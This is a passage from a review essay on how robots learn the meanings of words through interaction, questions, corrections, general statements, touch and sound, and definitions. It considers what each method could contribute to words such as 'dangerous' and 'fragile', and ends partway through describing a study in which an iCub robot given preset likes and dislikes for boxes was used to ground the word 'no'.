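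A robot can also ask for the negative examples it lacks. Thomason, Sinapov and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Multi-Modal Grounded Linguistic Semantics by Playing "I Spy"*, had a robot arm play a version of the children's game with 42 people. Four household objects stood on the table, and the person described one of them in a phrase such as "silver, round, and empty". The robot dropped the filler words and gave each object $i$ the score

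$$S(i) = \sum_{p \in H} G_p(i)$$

where $H$ is the set of remaining words and $G_p(i)$ is the verdict of the classifier for word $p$, from −1 for a confident no to 1 for a confident yes. It guessed the objects in order of score until the person confirmed one. That object became a positive example for every word in the phrase.

The negative examples came from the robot's own turn. It described an object in up to three words and waited for the person to find it. Then it asked whether the person would use each of up to five words for that object. These included the words it had just used, and it picked the rest at random, favouring words whose classifiers gave uncertain results for the object. People hardly ever say without being asked that a word does not fit an object.

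The robot always played with objects it had not trained on. Someone guessing at random among four objects needs 2.5 guesses on average. A version of the robot that used sound and touch as well as vision needed significantly fewer after training on just eight objects, while a version with vision alone never did significantly better than chance. When people guessed from the robot's descriptions, they still needed about 2.5 guesses at the end. Thomason and colleagues suspect that classifiers with very few examples looked perfectly reliable, so the robot chose their words too readily. The average F1 against people's answers was 0.354 for the version with all the senses and 0.196 for vision alone. Both scores are low, so the robot had not learned most of its words well from a few questions per game.

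A robot can also ask which kind of property a word names, which the 2012 system of Matuszek and colleagues had to infer from many scenes. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2012) describes an agent that controls a robot arm over a table of foam blocks. When the agent first hears "orange", it asks whether the word is a colour, a size or a shape. The answer tells it which of its three sets of features to use, and the teacher then gives it a first example by saying "this is orange". Such an agent would not need a second scene to decide whether "dax" names a colour or a shape.

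One unknown word often leads to another. When the instructor told the agent to store an orange triangle, it had to ask about "orange", then about the goal of storing, and then about the word "in" from the instructor's answer. It kept a stack of unfinished questions so that it could find its way back to the command. On average, it needed very few examples:

| Kind of word | Examples needed | Correct after training |
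|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 per colour | 100% |
| Size | 1.5 per size | 100% |
| Shape | 12.9 per shape | 96% |
| Preposition | 3.17 per preposition | 94% |
| Verb | 1.26 per command | 100% |

The task was easy, with four colours, two sizes and four shapes. The agent's speed also depends on features that its designers prepared for each possible answer. If the agent asked whether "dangerous" was a colour, a size or a shape, the instructor would have to say that it was none of them.

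Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog*, built similar questions into a robot's errands. For each part of a command, such as the object to fetch or the room to take it to, the robot keeps a probability distribution $B$ over the possibilities. When the user clarifies the command, it updates the distribution to

$$B \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,B + \rho\,B_x$$

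where $B_x$ is what the new answer suggests by itself and $\rho$ is 0.5. It then asks about whatever is still unclear.

If the command contains an unknown word that seems to describe an object, the robot asks whether the word refers to a property such as colour, shape or weight. It then asks whether any known word with similar uses means the same. In one demonstration, an experimenter told the robot to move a "rattling" container from a lounge to an office. The robot asked whether "rattling" meant the same as "empty", and the experimenter said no. It then asked for objects that the word did and did not fit, and the experimenter picked up a jar of pills, a water bottle and a container half full of beans. With two positive examples and one negative, the robot went to the lounge and found a rattling container. A robot had already dropped, pushed and lifted all the objects and recorded the sounds,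 so the dialogue only had to connect the word to the recordings.

The researchers also trained the system in conversations with online workers, from which it acquired 25 new concepts. They compared it with the untrained version on three kinds of errand:

| Errand | Questions, untrained | Questions, trained | Usability, untrained | Usability, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to a place | 3.02 | 1.35 | 3.09 | 3.76 |
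| Delivering an object | 6.81 | 7.50 | 3.20 | 3.87 |
| Moving an object between rooms | 22.3 | 19.6 | 3.37 | 3.93 |

All three usability ratings rose significantly, though none reached the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. None of the changes in the number of questions was significant. That count covers only conversations that ended with the correct task, and across the different versions fewer than 10% of workers reached the correct task for the hardest errand. So the study shows that a robot can learn words in the middle of a job, but not that this learning saves its users many questions later.

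In *SECURE*, a framework by Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues (2024), the robot learns when a question is worth asking. Suppose the instructor wants "the two granny smith apples" in a basket and the robot has never heard of granny smiths. It can ask about them, which burdens the instructor, or act on its best guess and risk a serious mistake. It also uses the logical consequences of what the instructor says. "The two granny smith apples", for example, normally implies that there are exactly two, so once the robot has identified both, it can treat every other object in the scene as a negative example. To apply the same trade-off to "dangerous", someone would have to decide how much worse an injury is than an unnecessary question, which is itself a judgement about harm.

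### Corrections that contain unknown words

Often a teacher speaks up only after the robot has made a mistake. Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, had in mind warehouse work, where a packer might be told "don't put heavy things above eggs". To keep the vision simple, they replaced properties like "heavy" and "fragile" with colours. Their simulated agent has to stack ten blocks in one tower. It doesn't know the rules for the tower or any colour words, but it can measure each block's colour as three numbers.

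When the agent breaks a rule, the teacher says something like "No, put red blocks on blue blocks". This can mean that every red block must sit on a blue one, or that every blue block must have a red one on top:

$$r_{\text{red}} = \forall x.\, \mathrm{red}(x) \rightarrow \exists y.\, \mathrm{on}(x,y) \wedge \mathrm{blue}(y)$$

$$r_{\text{blue}} = \forall y.\, \mathrm{blue}(y) \rightarrow \exists x.\, \mathrm{on}(x,y) \wedge \mathrm{red}(x)$$

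The agent therefore has to work out the colours and the rule together. It can do so because a correction means that the scene must violate the rule, whereas a description is supposed to fit the scene. Suppose the teacher points at the tower just after the agent has put block $o_1$ on block $o_2$. If the teacher means $r_{\text{red}}$, then $o_1$ is red and $o_2$ is not blue. If the teacher means $r_{\text{blue}}$, then $o_2$ is blue and $o_1$ is not red.

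Say the agent's current estimates are 0.8 that $o_1$ is red and 0.3 that $o_2$ is blue. The two readings then have the weights

$$r_{\text{red}}: 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56 \qquad r_{\text{blue}}: 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$$

so the probability of $r_{\text{red}}$ is $0.56/0.62 \approx 0.90$. The estimate that $o_1$ is red rises to 0.90 as well, and the estimate that $o_2$ is blue falls to 0.10. One correction has given the agent a probable rule, a positive example of "red" and a negative example of "blue". If both estimates had been 0.5, the two readings would have been equally likely and the agent would have needed more corrections to tell them apart.

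The teacher sometimes objects before the tower breaks any rule, because a block still on the table can no longer be placed without breaking one. The teacher then points at that block, and the agent interprets the correction using a slightly different set of constraints.

Appelgren and Lascarides compared this agent with one that used only the "no" and the pointing. Each agent built 50 towers under each of four sets of rules. The agent that used the words made fewer mistakes under all four sets, and under most of them it eventually made almost none. The other agent did so only when there was a single rule. Words helped most when three rules all mentioned red, because what the agent learned about "red" from one rule applied to the other two. When the three rules shared no colour, the gap between the agents was much smaller.

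In the single-rule task, the agent that used the words learned the rule as the teacher meant it, while the other accumulated 25 rules about invented categories such as "C15", each based on the colour of a particular block. The teacher in these experiments was a program that, unlike a human teacher, never made a mistake and always followed the same known strategy.

### General statements

A general statement can replace many examples. In *Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations*, Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2023) consider a restaurant robot that must tell brandy glasses from burgundy glasses. The teacher says "Brandy glasses have short stems". Linguists call such a sentence a generic because it is about a kind of thing rather than a particular one.

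The robot stores the sentence as a rule and combines it with what it sees. Suppose its vision gives a glass a probability of 0.61 of being a brandy glass, 0.62 of being a burgundy glass and 0.90 of having a short stem. The stored sentence adds two penalties. One applies if the robot classifies something as a brandy glass but denies it a short stem, and the other if it accepts a short stem on something it does not classify as a brandy glass. The robot can break either rule, but a combination of verdicts that respects the rule gets 19 times the weight, since Park and colleagues set the robot's reliance on its rules at 0.95 and $0.95/0.05 = 19$. The visual probabilities become odds in the same way, 1.564 for the brandy glass and 9 for the short stem:

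| Brandy glass? | Short stem? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1.564 × 9 × 19 × 19 ≈ 5,081 |
| yes | no | 1.564 × 19 ≈ 30 |
| no | yes | 9 × 19 = 171 |
| no | no | 19 × 19 = 361 |

The rows with a brandy glass hold about 91% of the total weight, so the probability rises from 0.61 to 0.91. The same sentence will affect how the robot judges every glass it sees from then on, without any new pictures.

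The probability of a burgundy glass is still 0.62, because the sentence doesn't mention burgundy glasses. But if the teacher was answering the question "How are brandy glasses and burgundy glasses different?", the answer implies that burgundy glasses don't have short stems. Adding that rule in the same way would lower the probability of a burgundy glass to about 0.17. The answer also suggests, less reliably, that the two kinds of glass are otherwise alike. If the robot knows burgundy glasses have wide bowls, it can assume brandy glasses do too. It drops such an assumption when it remembers a counterexample.

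Park and colleagues tested these inferences with simulated teachers and computer-generated images. The scores below are for three kinds of glass and measure how well the robot ranked the right glasses above the wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score:

| What the robot learns from | After 5 mistakes | After 15 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.372 | 0.478 | 0.507 |
| "No" and the correct name | 0.371 | 0.494 | 0.529 |
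| General statements as well | 0.719 | 0.743 | 0.750 |
| Implied differences as well | 0.727 | 0.797 | 0.805 |
| Implied similarities as well | 0.744 | 0.803 | 0.811 |

After five mistakes, a robot that used general statements did much better than one that heard only the correct names did after thirty. With five kinds of glass, it scored 0.551 after ten mistakes, against 0.426 after sixty for names alone. Using the implied differences cut the rate at which the robot mistook brandy glasses for burgundy glasses from 91% to 24%, and the rate of the opposite mistake from 30% to 19%. The gain from implied similarities was too small to be sure of.

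Much of this saving depends on earlier training, because a robot that didn't know what a stem was could not have used the sentence. Before the lessons began, the robot could recognise stems and bowls with 98% accuracy and attributes such as "short" with 86%.

Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025), in *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, studied what happens when this earlier knowledge is poor. The robot learns to identify types of toy truck, and when it gives a wrong answer, the teacher asks why. The robot might point at a part and say it thought that was a dumper, the tipping container on a dump truck. If the part is something else, the teacher says so and the robot gains a negative example of "dumper". If it is a dumper, the teacher can explain that container trucks have dumpers too and name a part that distinguishes the two types.

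With four types of truck, robots that used general statements made fewer mistakes over 120 lessons than robots that learned only from names, and robots that also explained their answers made fewer still. With five types that shared some parts, and robots that were initially poor at recognising parts, general statements alone made performance slightly worse than no statements, because the robots applied correct rules to parts they had misidentified. Robots that also explained their answers did slightly better than those without statements, because the explanations let the teacher correct their recognition of parts. Explanations helped less when the robots were already good at recognising parts, and the difference was then no longer statistically significant.

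### Rules about danger

"Knives left pointing out are dangerous" has the same form as "Brandy glasses have short stems":

$$\mathrm{knife}(x) \wedge \mathrm{pointsOut}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{dangerous}(x)$$

A robot that can recognise a knife and see which way it points can apply this rule at once, without anyone getting hurt and without a classifier for what danger looks like. This is an advantage over learning from examples, because the teacher passes on a conclusion from accidents that the robot never witnessed. None of these studies taught a robot evaluative words, but the logic allows "dangerous" to appear in a rule.

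However, the penalties that worked for glasses could be harmful here. One of them makes the robot doubt any property that none of its rules explains. Suppose the robot's only rule about danger is the one about knives, and it gives a kettle at the edge of the counter a 0.5 probability of being dangerous. The kettle is not a knife, so calling it dangerous would break the second kind of rule. The weights that Park and colleagues used would lower the probability from 0.5 to $1/(1+19) = 0.05$. The robot would treat the teacher's short list of hazards as nearly complete. A designer could remove this penalty for "dangerous", but would first have to know that the word needs different treatment.

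Implied differences carry a similar risk. If a parent answers "which of these things are dangerous?" with "the knives", the robot may conclude that everything else on the counter is safe. That conclusion is reasonable only if the parent thought of every hazard there. Park and colleagues assume that the teacher's knowledge is correct and complete, which is easier to accept for the parts of a wine glass than for the hazards in a kitchen.

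Generics also have exceptions. Birds fly, but penguins don't, and a knife pointing outward inside a locked display case is not dangerous. Park and colleagues note that their system did not model exceptions to general rules, and leave them for future work. The rule about knives also doesn't include a reason. A person who hears it will probably turn a skewer round too, because they understand how someone could get hurt, but the formula above applies only to knives.

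"No, that's dangerous" is a much less informative correction than "No, put red blocks on blue blocks". The robot learns that something is wrong but not which properties matter, much like the agent that used only "no" and pointing. The robot could build up a long list of situations to avoid without finding what they have in common. It would learn more about this hazard from "No, turn the handle inwards", even though that correction contains no evaluative word.

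Explanations may be the most useful of these methods for evaluative words. If a robot calls a hot steel pan safe and says this is because the pan is round, the teacher learns that it is using roundness as a proxy for safety, which a test on similar pans might not have revealed. But the robot must be able to put its reasons into words. The truck-learning robot left out explanations such as "it looked like a dump truck" because they give the teacher nothing to correct, and a classifier that relies on the overall look of a scene may not be able to produce anything more specific.

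### When a question implies a judgement

Asking for clarification can itself do harm when a command is wrong to carry out. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2022) give the example of a person who tells a robot to punch "the student" when two students are possible referents. Existing dialogue systems typically work out what a phrase refers to before they check whether the action is allowed, so the robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob. When the person says Alice, the robot refuses, but its question has already suggested that it would punch one of them, and refusing to punch Alice doesn't rule out that it would punch Bob.

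Jackson and Williams explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker asks only for information that matters to the task. A robot that would refuse both versions of the command would not need the answer, so people infer that it is willing to obey at least one. In earlier experiments, people who watched such an exchange became more inclined to think the robot would consider the act permissible, and they also judged the act more permissible themselves.

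The remedy is to do the moral reasoning before asking. For each possible meaning of the command, the robot simulates the action in a temporary copy of its model of the world. It checks whether the action is possible and whether it involves anything on a list of forbidden actions and states. What it says depends on how many meanings pass:

- If several pass, it asks which one the person meant and mentions only those.
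- If one passes, it states its assumption and starts on the task.
- If none pass, it explains why it cannot carry out each of them.

If the robot is told to "get the notebook" and there are two, it asks which one. If it is told to "destroy the notebook", it refuses to destroy either. If it is told to "get the vase" and isn't allowed to touch the fragile one, it says it assumes the person means the plastic one and fetches that. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong, for instance if the person meant a third vase that the robot can't see. The robot could ask for confirmation when such a mistake would be serious.

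They tested the remedy with 80 online participants, who each watched one of two videos. In both, a man alone in an office asks a humanoid robot to steal the cash box for him, and there are two cash boxes. In one video, the robot asks whether he means the green or the red one. In the other, it says that it cannot steal either because stealing is forbidden. A Bayes factor measures how much better the results fit the predicted difference than no difference, and all four predictions did well:

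| Prediction for the robot that refused | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Viewers find the robot more intelligent | 797.6 |
| Viewers find its response more appropriate | 7,691.4 |
| Viewers find the theft less permissible | 18.7 |
| Viewers think the robot finds the theft less permissible | 12,924.4 |

The evidence that the robot's answer affected people's own moral judgement is the weakest of the four, though still strong by the usual standards. The study had no group that saw neither response, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm against stealing, or the question may have weakened it. The video with the question also stopped before the robot could refuse. Jackson and Williams think a later refusal might have narrowed the differences but would not have removed them.

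The remedy works only if the robot already knows what is forbidden. In the experiment, its list of forbidden actions included stealing. A robot still learning what "dangerous" means might hear "give the baby the knife", find two knives and nothing on its list against either, and ask which one was meant. It should instead ask whether a baby ought to have a knife at all, but it would already have to know something about danger to see that this request needs such a question and a request for a spoon does not.

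## Learning words for properties that cannot be seen

A camera image of a baby and a knife doesn't show why the two should be kept apart. It also doesn't show simpler properties, such as how heavy a closed tin is or whether it is empty. Robots have learned words for some of these properties by picking objects up, and other words from definitions. Experiments with people suggest that the rest of a sentence can also reveal a lot about the meaning of a word that refers to nothing visible.

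### What lifting and shaking add

In *Learning Relational Object Categories Using Behavioral Exploration and Multimodal Perception* (2014), Sinapov, Schenck and Stoytchev gave a humanoid torso 36 plastic jars of the same size. The jars came in three colours and three weights and held glass marbles, rice, beans or screws, with one jar for every combination. The robot looked at each jar, then performed ten actions on it, such as lifting, shaking, dropping and pressing, while recording the sound and the torque in the seven joints of its arm. It did this ten times per jar, for a total of 3,600 actions.

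For every word, the robot trained a separate classifier on each pairing of an action with a type of sensor data, such as the sound of shaking. There were 22 such pairings. It then added up the classifiers' outputs, giving more weight to the reliable ones. The measure of reliability was Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of verdicts that are correct and $p_e$ is the share that would be correct by chance. Kappa is useful for words that rarely apply. If 4 of 32 objects are pink, a classifier that always returns "not pink" is right 87.5% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

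The robot could recognise colours only by looking. It recognised the contents best from the sound of shaking and rattling, and the weight from the joint torques in many different actions. Sinapov and colleagues think it learned the weight words fastest because so many actions revealed weight. Once it had trained on 24 jars, its kappa on the other 12 had reached 1 for most words. It also learned "heavier than" and "same contents", using the differences between its readings from two jars. When it had only five jars to train on, it did much better on a new word if it could reuse how much it had relied on each action and sense for related words. For example, a robot that already knows "red", "green" and "blue" does not have to discover that "same colour" depends on looking.

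Ordinary household objects are less tidy. The robot that Thomason and colleagues trained through games of "I Spy" had previously handled 32 cups, bottles, cans and other containers, five times each, with seven different actions. It scored word $p$ for object $i$ in a similar way:

$$G_p(i) = \sum_{c} \kappa_c\, M_c(i)$$

where $c$ runs over 18 pairings of an action with a type of data, and $M_c(i)$ is that classifier's average verdict on the object, between −1 and 1. For "fat", the most reliable evidence was the sound of grasping, because the finger motors stop sooner when they close on something wide.

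Touch and sound raised the average F1 for the robot's words, but the benefit varied a lot between words. In five cases the difference was at least 0.3 and the robot had enough labelled objects for a fair comparison:

| Word | Change in F1 when the robot also used touch and sound |
|---|---|
| can | +0.857 |
| tall | +0.516 |
| half-full | +0.462 |
| yellow | +0.312 |
| pink | −0.3 |

The arm meets resistance sooner when it presses down on a tall object, and a half-full container weighs more than an empty one and less than a full one. Metal cans probably sound distinctive, though the researchers don't discuss this. The gain for "yellow" means little, since neither version of the robot recognised yellow things well. For "pink", the extra senses seem to have made recognition worse.

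The robot also linked "blue" to weight, with a correlation of 0.549 between its judgments and the objects' measured weights. This was very unlikely to happen with the jars, because every colour came in every weight. A robot that handles objects has more properties to consider as the meaning of a word, and some of them will correlate with the correct one by chance.

In *Grounding Antonym Adjective Pairs through Interaction*, Forbes, Chung and colleagues taught a small humanoid robot pairs of opposite adjectives. The user lays a sheet of paper on the robot's arms and says "light", then replaces it with a cardboard box and says "heavy". For each word, the robot stores the average and variance of 12 measurements, including the load on its feet, the brightness of the room and the distance to the nearest object. It later uses these values to calculate a probability for each of the two words from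 new measurements. If the probabilities differ by no more than 0.1, it calls the load neither heavy nor light. If they differ by more than 0.1 but no more than 0.3, it answers "more heavy than light" or the reverse.

Pairs of opposites reduce the shortage of negative examples, since everything the user calls heavy is also an example of something that isn't light. Forbes and colleagues demonstrated the system on six pairs but didn't measure its accuracy. In one mistake they report, the robot associated "touching" with having someone close by as well as with the touch sensors, because the user had to walk up and put a hand on its head to teach the word. "Safe" and "dangerous" would be a natural pair to add, but the robot could make a similar mistake. A parent who says "dangerous" is often hurrying towards a child, so a robot could easily associate the word with hurrying.

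### Definitions built from grounded words

Harnad's learner recognised its first zebra because it already knew horses and stripes. In *An Embodied Model for Sensorimotor Grounding and Grounding Transfer*, Cangelosi and Riga (2006) tested the same idea with actions in a physics simulation. They programmed one robot by hand to demonstrate movements, and a second robot learned from it. The second robot's neural network had 26 input units for action names, eight hidden units, and eight outputs that set the forces on its joints.

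In the first stage, the learner received a name such as CLOSE_LEFT_ARM while the demonstrator performed the action. At each of 100 time steps, an algorithm compared the two robots' joint angles and estimated the force that would bring the learner closer to the demonstrator's posture. The learner's network then adjusted its weights to produce that force in response to the name. It learned eight basic actions this way.

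After that, the learner got definitions without demonstrations, such as "GRAB is CLOSE_LEFT_ARM and CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM". It processed this one as follows:

1. It activated the input for CLOSE_LEFT_ARM and recorded the forces the network produced at all 100 time steps, without sending them to the joints.
2. It activated the input for GRAB and adjusted the network so that GRAB produced the recorded forces.
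3. It repeated both steps with CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM.

Cangelosi and Riga call this grounding transfer. The robot first learned five words, such as GRAB, and then three more defined using those five. CARRY, for example, was defined as GRAB and MOVE_FORWARD. To learn a new word, the robot rehearsed movements it could already make and used them as training data. Its separate hidden units for the left arm, right arm, shoulders and wheels were meant to help it combine movements.

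At the end of training, the robot could perform all 16 actions when given their names. The average error in its final posture was 0.08 for the basic actions, 0.05 for the first set of defined words and 0.09 for the second. Its path to that posture was less accurate, and the accuracy fell with each level of definition. A robot can therefore act on a word that it knows only from a definition that uses other defined words, but with some loss of precision.

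The main weakness is that the network uses so little of the definition. The program that reads the sentence discards "is" and "and", so the network receives only the new word and the two old ones. This works for GRAB, because grabbing consists of doing both actions. Defining "unicorn" as a horse with a horn is harder, since the horn has to be on the horse's head. A definition that depends on "if", "not" or "likely" would lose most of its meaning along with those words.

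Later experiments used iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. In *A Review of Abstract Concept Learning in Embodied Agents and Robots*, Cangelosi and Stramandinoli (2018) describe one in which a simulated iCub learned "receive" as push, grasp and pull, and then "accept" as receive and smile. They point out that "smile" referred to a facial movement, not an emotion. The robot's "accept" therefore covers taking a present with a smile, even if one intends to throw it away, but not accepting an apology.

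"Use" and "make" are harder to define because they have no movement of their own. Using a knife looks nothing like using a brush, and what counts as making depends on the result, such as a slice or a hole. Stramandinoli, Marocco and Cangelosi (2016), in *Making sense of words*, trained a recurrent neural network, a type that can handle sequences, on words together with data from iCub's cameras and joints. The training had three stages:

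| Stage | What the network receives | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Before language | The size, colour and shape of toy tools, and simple movements such as push and pull | To build actions from movements, such as cutting from repeated pushing and pulling |
| Concrete words | Phrases such as "cut with a knife", with the tool and the movement | Which words go with which tools and actions |
| Abstract words | Phrases such as "use a knife" | To connect "use" to the action it already associates with the knife |

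After training, the robot responded to "use" by performing the action that suited the tool in front of it. When Stramandinoli and colleagues gave it commands that did not match what it saw, it performed the action associated with the object it saw. This is reasonable for "use", because the object mostly determines which action is meant. A robot that treated "dangerous" the same way would apply the word to a knife whether it was in a drawer or in a toddler's hand.

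Some of the field's own researchers think these results are narrow. In *Abstract Concept Learning in Cognitive Robots*, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2021) reviewed the work, much of which Cangelosi had helped to produce, and called the existing models "relatively naïve". Each model simulates a single aspect of learning and was tested on what they call "dummy tasks", and there is little evidence that the models would work in realistic settings. They add that nobody has yet shown whether the approach extends to concepts such as politics. "Use" is abstract only in the sense that it covers many movements, all of which the robot can perform, whereas "dangerous" is not something anyone can perform.

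A word can also get meaning from related words without a definition. *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics* (Utsumi, 2022) compared two ways of representing an abstract word visually, as a list of numbers. One used pictures of the abstract concept itself. The other used pictures of concrete words that are related to the abstract word in text, so that "love" could be represented by pictures of kissing. A neural network then used these representations, together with information from text, to predict how people represent the concepts. Its predictions for abstract words were significantly better with the pictures of related concrete words.

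The visual features a robot links to "dangerous" would presumably come from knives, fires and cliffs. Those features might fairly summarize what people associate with danger, but they are still proxies.

### What people learn from scenes and from sentences

Children learn many words for things that nobody can point to. Gleitman, Cassidy and colleagues (2005), in *Hard Words*, ask how anyone could observe an instance of "probably". They also mention "fair", which children with siblings learn quickly even though fairness has no particular look. They argue that the sentence containing such a word gives children evidence about its meaning that they can't get from the scene.

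Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998), in *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, measured what people could learn from each source. They selected 24 nouns and 24 verbs that four mothers said often in recordings of play with toddlers aged 18 to 24 months. Adults watched muted clips from the recordings, with a beep whenever the mother said the hidden word. They saw six uses of each word, guessed after every beep, and then gave a final answer.

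The adults identified nouns far more successfully than verbs, which matches the order in which children learn them. In a second experiment, this difference was attributed to concreteness, since the nouns mothers use with small children mostly name visible things. Gleitman and colleagues note that children learn the verb "kiss" before the noun "idea", and usually "go" and "hit" before "think" and "know". Toddlers may not have the concept of thinking yet, but at least part of the difficulty must come from missing information, because adults have the concept and also struggled when they could only watch.

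In a third experiment, different groups tried to identify the 24 verbs from different kinds of evidence:

| Group | Evidence about the hidden verb |
|---|---|
| 1 | Silent scenes |
| 2 | The nouns that occurred with the verb |
| 3 | Silent scenes and those nouns |
| 4 | The grammar of the sentence, with nonsense words for the nouns and verbs |
| 5 | The grammar and the real nouns |
| 6 | The grammar, the real nouns and the scenes |

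Each group did better than the one before it, so people who read sentences full of nonsense words identified more verbs than people who watched the scenes and knew the nouns. In the invented sentence "Did you glorp that the blick is zimming?", for example, "glorp" takes a whole clause, as "think" and "know" do, so it can't mean "hit". The groups also differed in which verbs they identified, so grammar did more than improve guesses people could already make from the scenes.

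Grammar can also distinguish words that describe the same event. When John hands Mary a hat, a speaker may say that John gives it or that Mary gets it, and a silent video fits both descriptions. Gleitman and Trueswell therefore divide early word learning into two stages in *Easy Words* (2018). Children first learn by pairing words with scenes, and what they learn lets them build a second procedure that also uses sentence structure.

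People also don't seem to compare scenes as thoroughly as the algorithms of Siskind or Matuszek and colleagues. According to *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, learners settle on one meaning and keep it until something contradicts it, without remembering the alternatives or the details of earlier scenes. A child who first hears "dangerous" next to a stove might think it means "hot" until someone calls a cold knife dangerous.

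Grammar would narrow down the meaning of "dangerous" but not determine it. From "it's dangerous to touch that" and "that's dangerous for the baby", a learner could infer that the word can describe an action and its relation to a particular person. But "safe", "good" and "bad" fit into both sentences too. Gleitman and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit for verbs. "Freeze" and "burn" occur in the same structures, so the learner needs the scene to tell them apart. The scene may not distinguish "safe" from "dangerous", because most of the time nobody is harmed in either case. The learner would need more of the conversation, such as a parent saying "don't touch it" just before calling something dangerous.

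It is also unclear how much of this a robot could use. The adults in these experiments already knew what thinking was and only had to work out that the hidden word was "think". A robot that has never represented harm could work out from grammar what kind of word "dangerous" is and still have no concept to connect it to.

### "Fragile" and the cost of finding out

None of these experiments taught a robot the word "fragile", but they make it possible to estimate what each method would contribute. The handling methods depend on repetition, and the robots performed every action five or ten times on each object. A robot can't do that when the decisive test destroys the object.

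In *Grounding semantic categories in behavioral interactions* (Sinapov, Schenck and colleagues, 2014), a robot performed nine actions, including crushing and dropping, on 100 objects to learn 20 category labels, such as "wicker baskets". Choosing its actions actively halved the time it needed to classify a new object. A household robot could choose its actions in a similar way but also take the likely damage into account, so that it would tap a glass long before dropping it. Tapping gives only indirect evidence of fragility, however, and the robot may learn that fragile things are light and ring when struck, then misjudge a thin steel cup as fragile.

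A definition avoids most of the breakage. Suppose the robot has learned "drop" by dropping things and "break" from a few cheap cups, and the teacher says that fragile things break when you drop them. Written as a simple rule, this would be

$$\mathrm{fragile}(x) \leftrightarrow \big(\mathrm{dropped}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{breaks}(x)\big)$$

In standard logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. The formula would therefore make every object that nobody has dropped fragile, including an anvil. The definition has to be about what would happen:

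$$\mathrm{fragile}(x) \quad\text{if}\quad P\big(\mathrm{breaks}(x) \mid \text{someone drops } x\big) > t$$

where $t$ is a threshold that someone has to choose, along with the height of the drop. To apply this, the robot needs a model that predicts the effects of actions on objects it hasn't tested. Baltazar's model was of this general kind, although it predicted movement and contact, not breakage. Grounding transfer in its 2006 form would not be enough. Given "FRAGILE is DROP and BREAK", the simulated robot would learn to respond to "fragile" by carrying out the movements for dropping and breaking.

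A robot can also learn which objects are fragile from what a teacher says, without anything being broken. If the teacher says "careful, that's fragile" about six different glasses, the robot gets six positive examples. It can connect these labels to what it felt and heard when it lifted or tapped the glasses, much as the robot in the later study by Thomason and colleagues connected "rattling" to sounds it had recorded earlier. The definition then helps with objects unlike these examples. It gives the robot a reason to classify an egg with the glasses, even though the two don't feel or sound alike.

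### Where a definition of "dangerous" stops

The decisive test of whether something is "dangerous" would injure someone. The robot can't safely judge by its own body instead, because a steel gripper can close on a knife blade or rest on a hot pan without the damage a hand would suffer. The robot therefore has to rely even more on what people tell it.

The obvious definition of "dangerous" is "likely to cause harm". A robot could learn how harm is caused without hurting anybody. If it knocks the handle of a pan of cold water, it learns how the pan tips and how far the water spreads, and hot oil will spill in roughly the same way. "Likely" is harder to learn because, as with "probably", nobody can observe an instance of it. But a robot that already predicts the effects of actions can connect the word to the probabilities in its predictions. It still has to learn from people how probable something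 must be before they call it likely, and they may call something dangerous even if the chance of a serious injury is small.

The robot still has to learn "harm", which the definition does not explain. The zebra definition works because "horse" and "stripes" are easier to ground than "zebra", but "harm" is no easier to ground than "dangerous". If the robot asks what "harm" means, the teacher may say "injury" or "making someone worse off". Injury includes bodily damage, some of which a camera could recognise, but "worse" is less specific than "dangerous" and gives the robot's sensors less to detect.

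The teacher could stop the chain with a list, defining harm as burns, cuts, broken bones and poisoning. This would be useful in a kitchen. The robot could learn to recognise many of these injuries from pictures and medical descriptions, and combine them with its predictions about pans and knives. It would then object to both the handle over the edge of the stove and the kettle, because it would expect either one to cause a scald.

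But the list leaves out choking, which a careful teacher would add, and many other harms that even a careful teacher would miss. It also covers cases that may not be harmful, such as a surgeon cutting a patient. Whether the operation harmed the patient depends partly on what would have happened without it. To extend the list correctly or recognise an exception, the robot would need to know why people object to burns and cuts.

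## Tying words to the robot's own motivational states

People object to burns partly because burns hurt. The robots described so far recorded colours, forces and sounds, but no reading counted as welcome or unwelcome to the robot itself. A group at the University of Hertfordshire proposed that some words get their meaning from what the learner wants or dislikes, and tested this by giving a robot simple likes and dislikes.

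Their test word was "no". It is usually one of a child's first ten words, but it doesn't name an object, so a classifier trained on pictures of objects would have nothing to match it to.

### A robot that likes and dislikes boxes

In *Robots That Say "No"*, Förster, Saunders and Nehaniv (2018) used iCub, the child-sized humanoid from the experiments on "use" and "accept". Ten people sat across a table from it and taught it the names of the shapes on five cardboard boxes. The participants did not know the study was about negation. The researchers asked them to imagine the robot was about two years old, and told them it would like some boxes and dislike others. Each person came for five sessions of about five minutes.

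The robot's liking was a single number between −1 and 1. When the person picked up a box, the software looked up the value for that box, and the robot reacted to it:

- If the value was positive, the robot smiled and held out its hand, palm up.
- If it was negative, the robot glanced at the box, frowned and turned its head away. If the box was still in front of it, it turned away again, which could look like a head shake.
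- If it was close to zero, the robot kept a neutral face and looked back and forth between the box and the person.

The researchers had set the values in a table in advance. Over the five sessions the robot liked each box twice, disliked it twice and was neutral about it once, so nobody could tell at the start of a session which boxes it would refuse.

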